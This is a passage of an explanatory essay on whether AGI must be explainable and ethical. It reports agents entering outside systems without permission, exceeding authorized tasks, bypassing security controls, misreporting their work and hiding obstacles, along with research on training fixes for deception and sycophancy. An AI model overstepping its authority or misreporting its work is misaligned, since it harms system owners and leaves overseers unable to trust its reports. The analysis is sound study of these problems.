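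Anthropic's models also entered outside organizations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty exercise with no permitted solution.

OpenAI attributes most misconduct in coding to agents being too eager to finish a task and treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. This is less sinister than planning to cause harm, but the difference matters little to the owner of a system that an agent enters. These incidents are strong evidence that current agents are not reliably ethical, but estimating how often they misbehave would require the total number of runs.

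In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to stop before a task was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. The persistence that helps an agent fix a hard bug can also lead it to bypass a security control, so better conduct won't come automatically with greater ability.

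OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI took less than two months to produce a model that met its own standard for release, but that standard is much lower than reliable ethical conduct.

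### Training that improves conduct

AI agents have become good at reducing some kinds of misconduct in other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and tried again.

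Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the agents found fixes for all ten problems without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests the researchers had withheld and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model started at 60 out of 100, the agents' method would raise its score to 94 and the humans' method would raise it to 68.

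Gurnee and colleagues improved honesty in a different way, by training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short reflection on its principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score, from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the ethical concepts that training had added to the model's internal activity, the score rose to 0.22, so most of the improvement came from those concepts. In this case, tracing causes also helped to explain better conduct.

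Both projects worked on failures that a grader could already score. The verifiability argument therefore seems to apply to ethics too, and honesty should improve fastest where lies are easy to detect. Anthropic's audits missed the behaviour behind its 2026 incidents, and developers can't train against a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Claim C would look much weaker if a few years of such training also stopped failures that nobody had tested for.

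### Whether AGI has to be explainable and ethical

Critics of claim C can reasonably object that general intelligence concerns what a system can do. A surgeon who cheats on his taxes and can't explain how he spots a tumour is still generally intelligent. By the same reasoning, an AI could be generally intelligent and still be opaque or unethical.

Extra conditions also make a late date easier to defend. Suppose that adaptability, explainability and ethical conduct each have a 70% chance of arriving by 2036, independently of one another. The chance that all three arrive by then is 34% (0.7^3), so Claim C would probably be right even though each quality, considered separately, would probably have arrived. The effect is smaller if progress on one quality helps with the others. The forecast also sets no passing standard for "ethical", so in 2036 its supporters could cite any recent scandal as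 evidence that AI does not yet qualify.

Supporters can reply that nobody should hand important work to a system whose reports they can't trust. This argument is most convincing when honesty is part of the job. A software agent that hides a known obstacle has done bad work. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for poor reporting, but it released GPT-6 Astra even though that model was harder to monitor. In practice, OpenAI has required acceptable conduct for release and has been more flexible about readable reasoning.

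Critics can also point out that people explain themselves poorly. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. As in the planted-hint test, the researchers knew what influenced the choice and checked whether the explanation mentioned it.

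This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect self-knowledge from an AGI, but it is less persuasive about trust. If an airline has forty human agents, each has different prejudices, and a passenger who gets an unfair answer can call again. One AI model could apply the same hidden bias to every passenger. However, an airline can test an AI by giving it the same case a thousand times with one fact changed, which it could never do with a person.

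The critics are right about the definition. General intelligence and trustworthy general intelligence should have separate forecast dates, because evidence about one can be weak evidence about the other. But the date for trustworthy general intelligence may matter more to people affected by an AI's decisions, as supporters point out.

### The refused refund

An AI that works in only one domain needs some of these qualities too. If the AI refused the passenger's refund because a death certificate was missing but cited the fare rule instead, she would give up rather than send the certificate. The airline also needs the reason to be accurate because a company may have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes, as Air Canada did.

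The airline doesn't need to trace the decision through the network. Ordinary software can apply the fare rule and record which rule it used, while the AI handles the conversation. For cases that require judgement, the airline can test the AI, for example by submitting 500 old requests twice and changing only the passenger's tone. If the AI refused 20% of the polite versions and 32% of the angry ones, the angry tone would account for about 60 extra refusals, whatever reasons the AI gave.

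Good conduct is also easier to enforce at a service desk. The airline can cap refunds, restrict which records the AI sees and block every action that isn't on a short list. Coding agents are harder to contain, because many useful jobs require them to run commands, install software and use passwords. Claim A therefore looks strongest in a domain where misconduct could do a lot of damage. If agents' conduct takes another decade to become trustworthy, companies may have to keep supervising much of their software work until then, and claim A could fail because agents still need supervision, even if their code is excellent.
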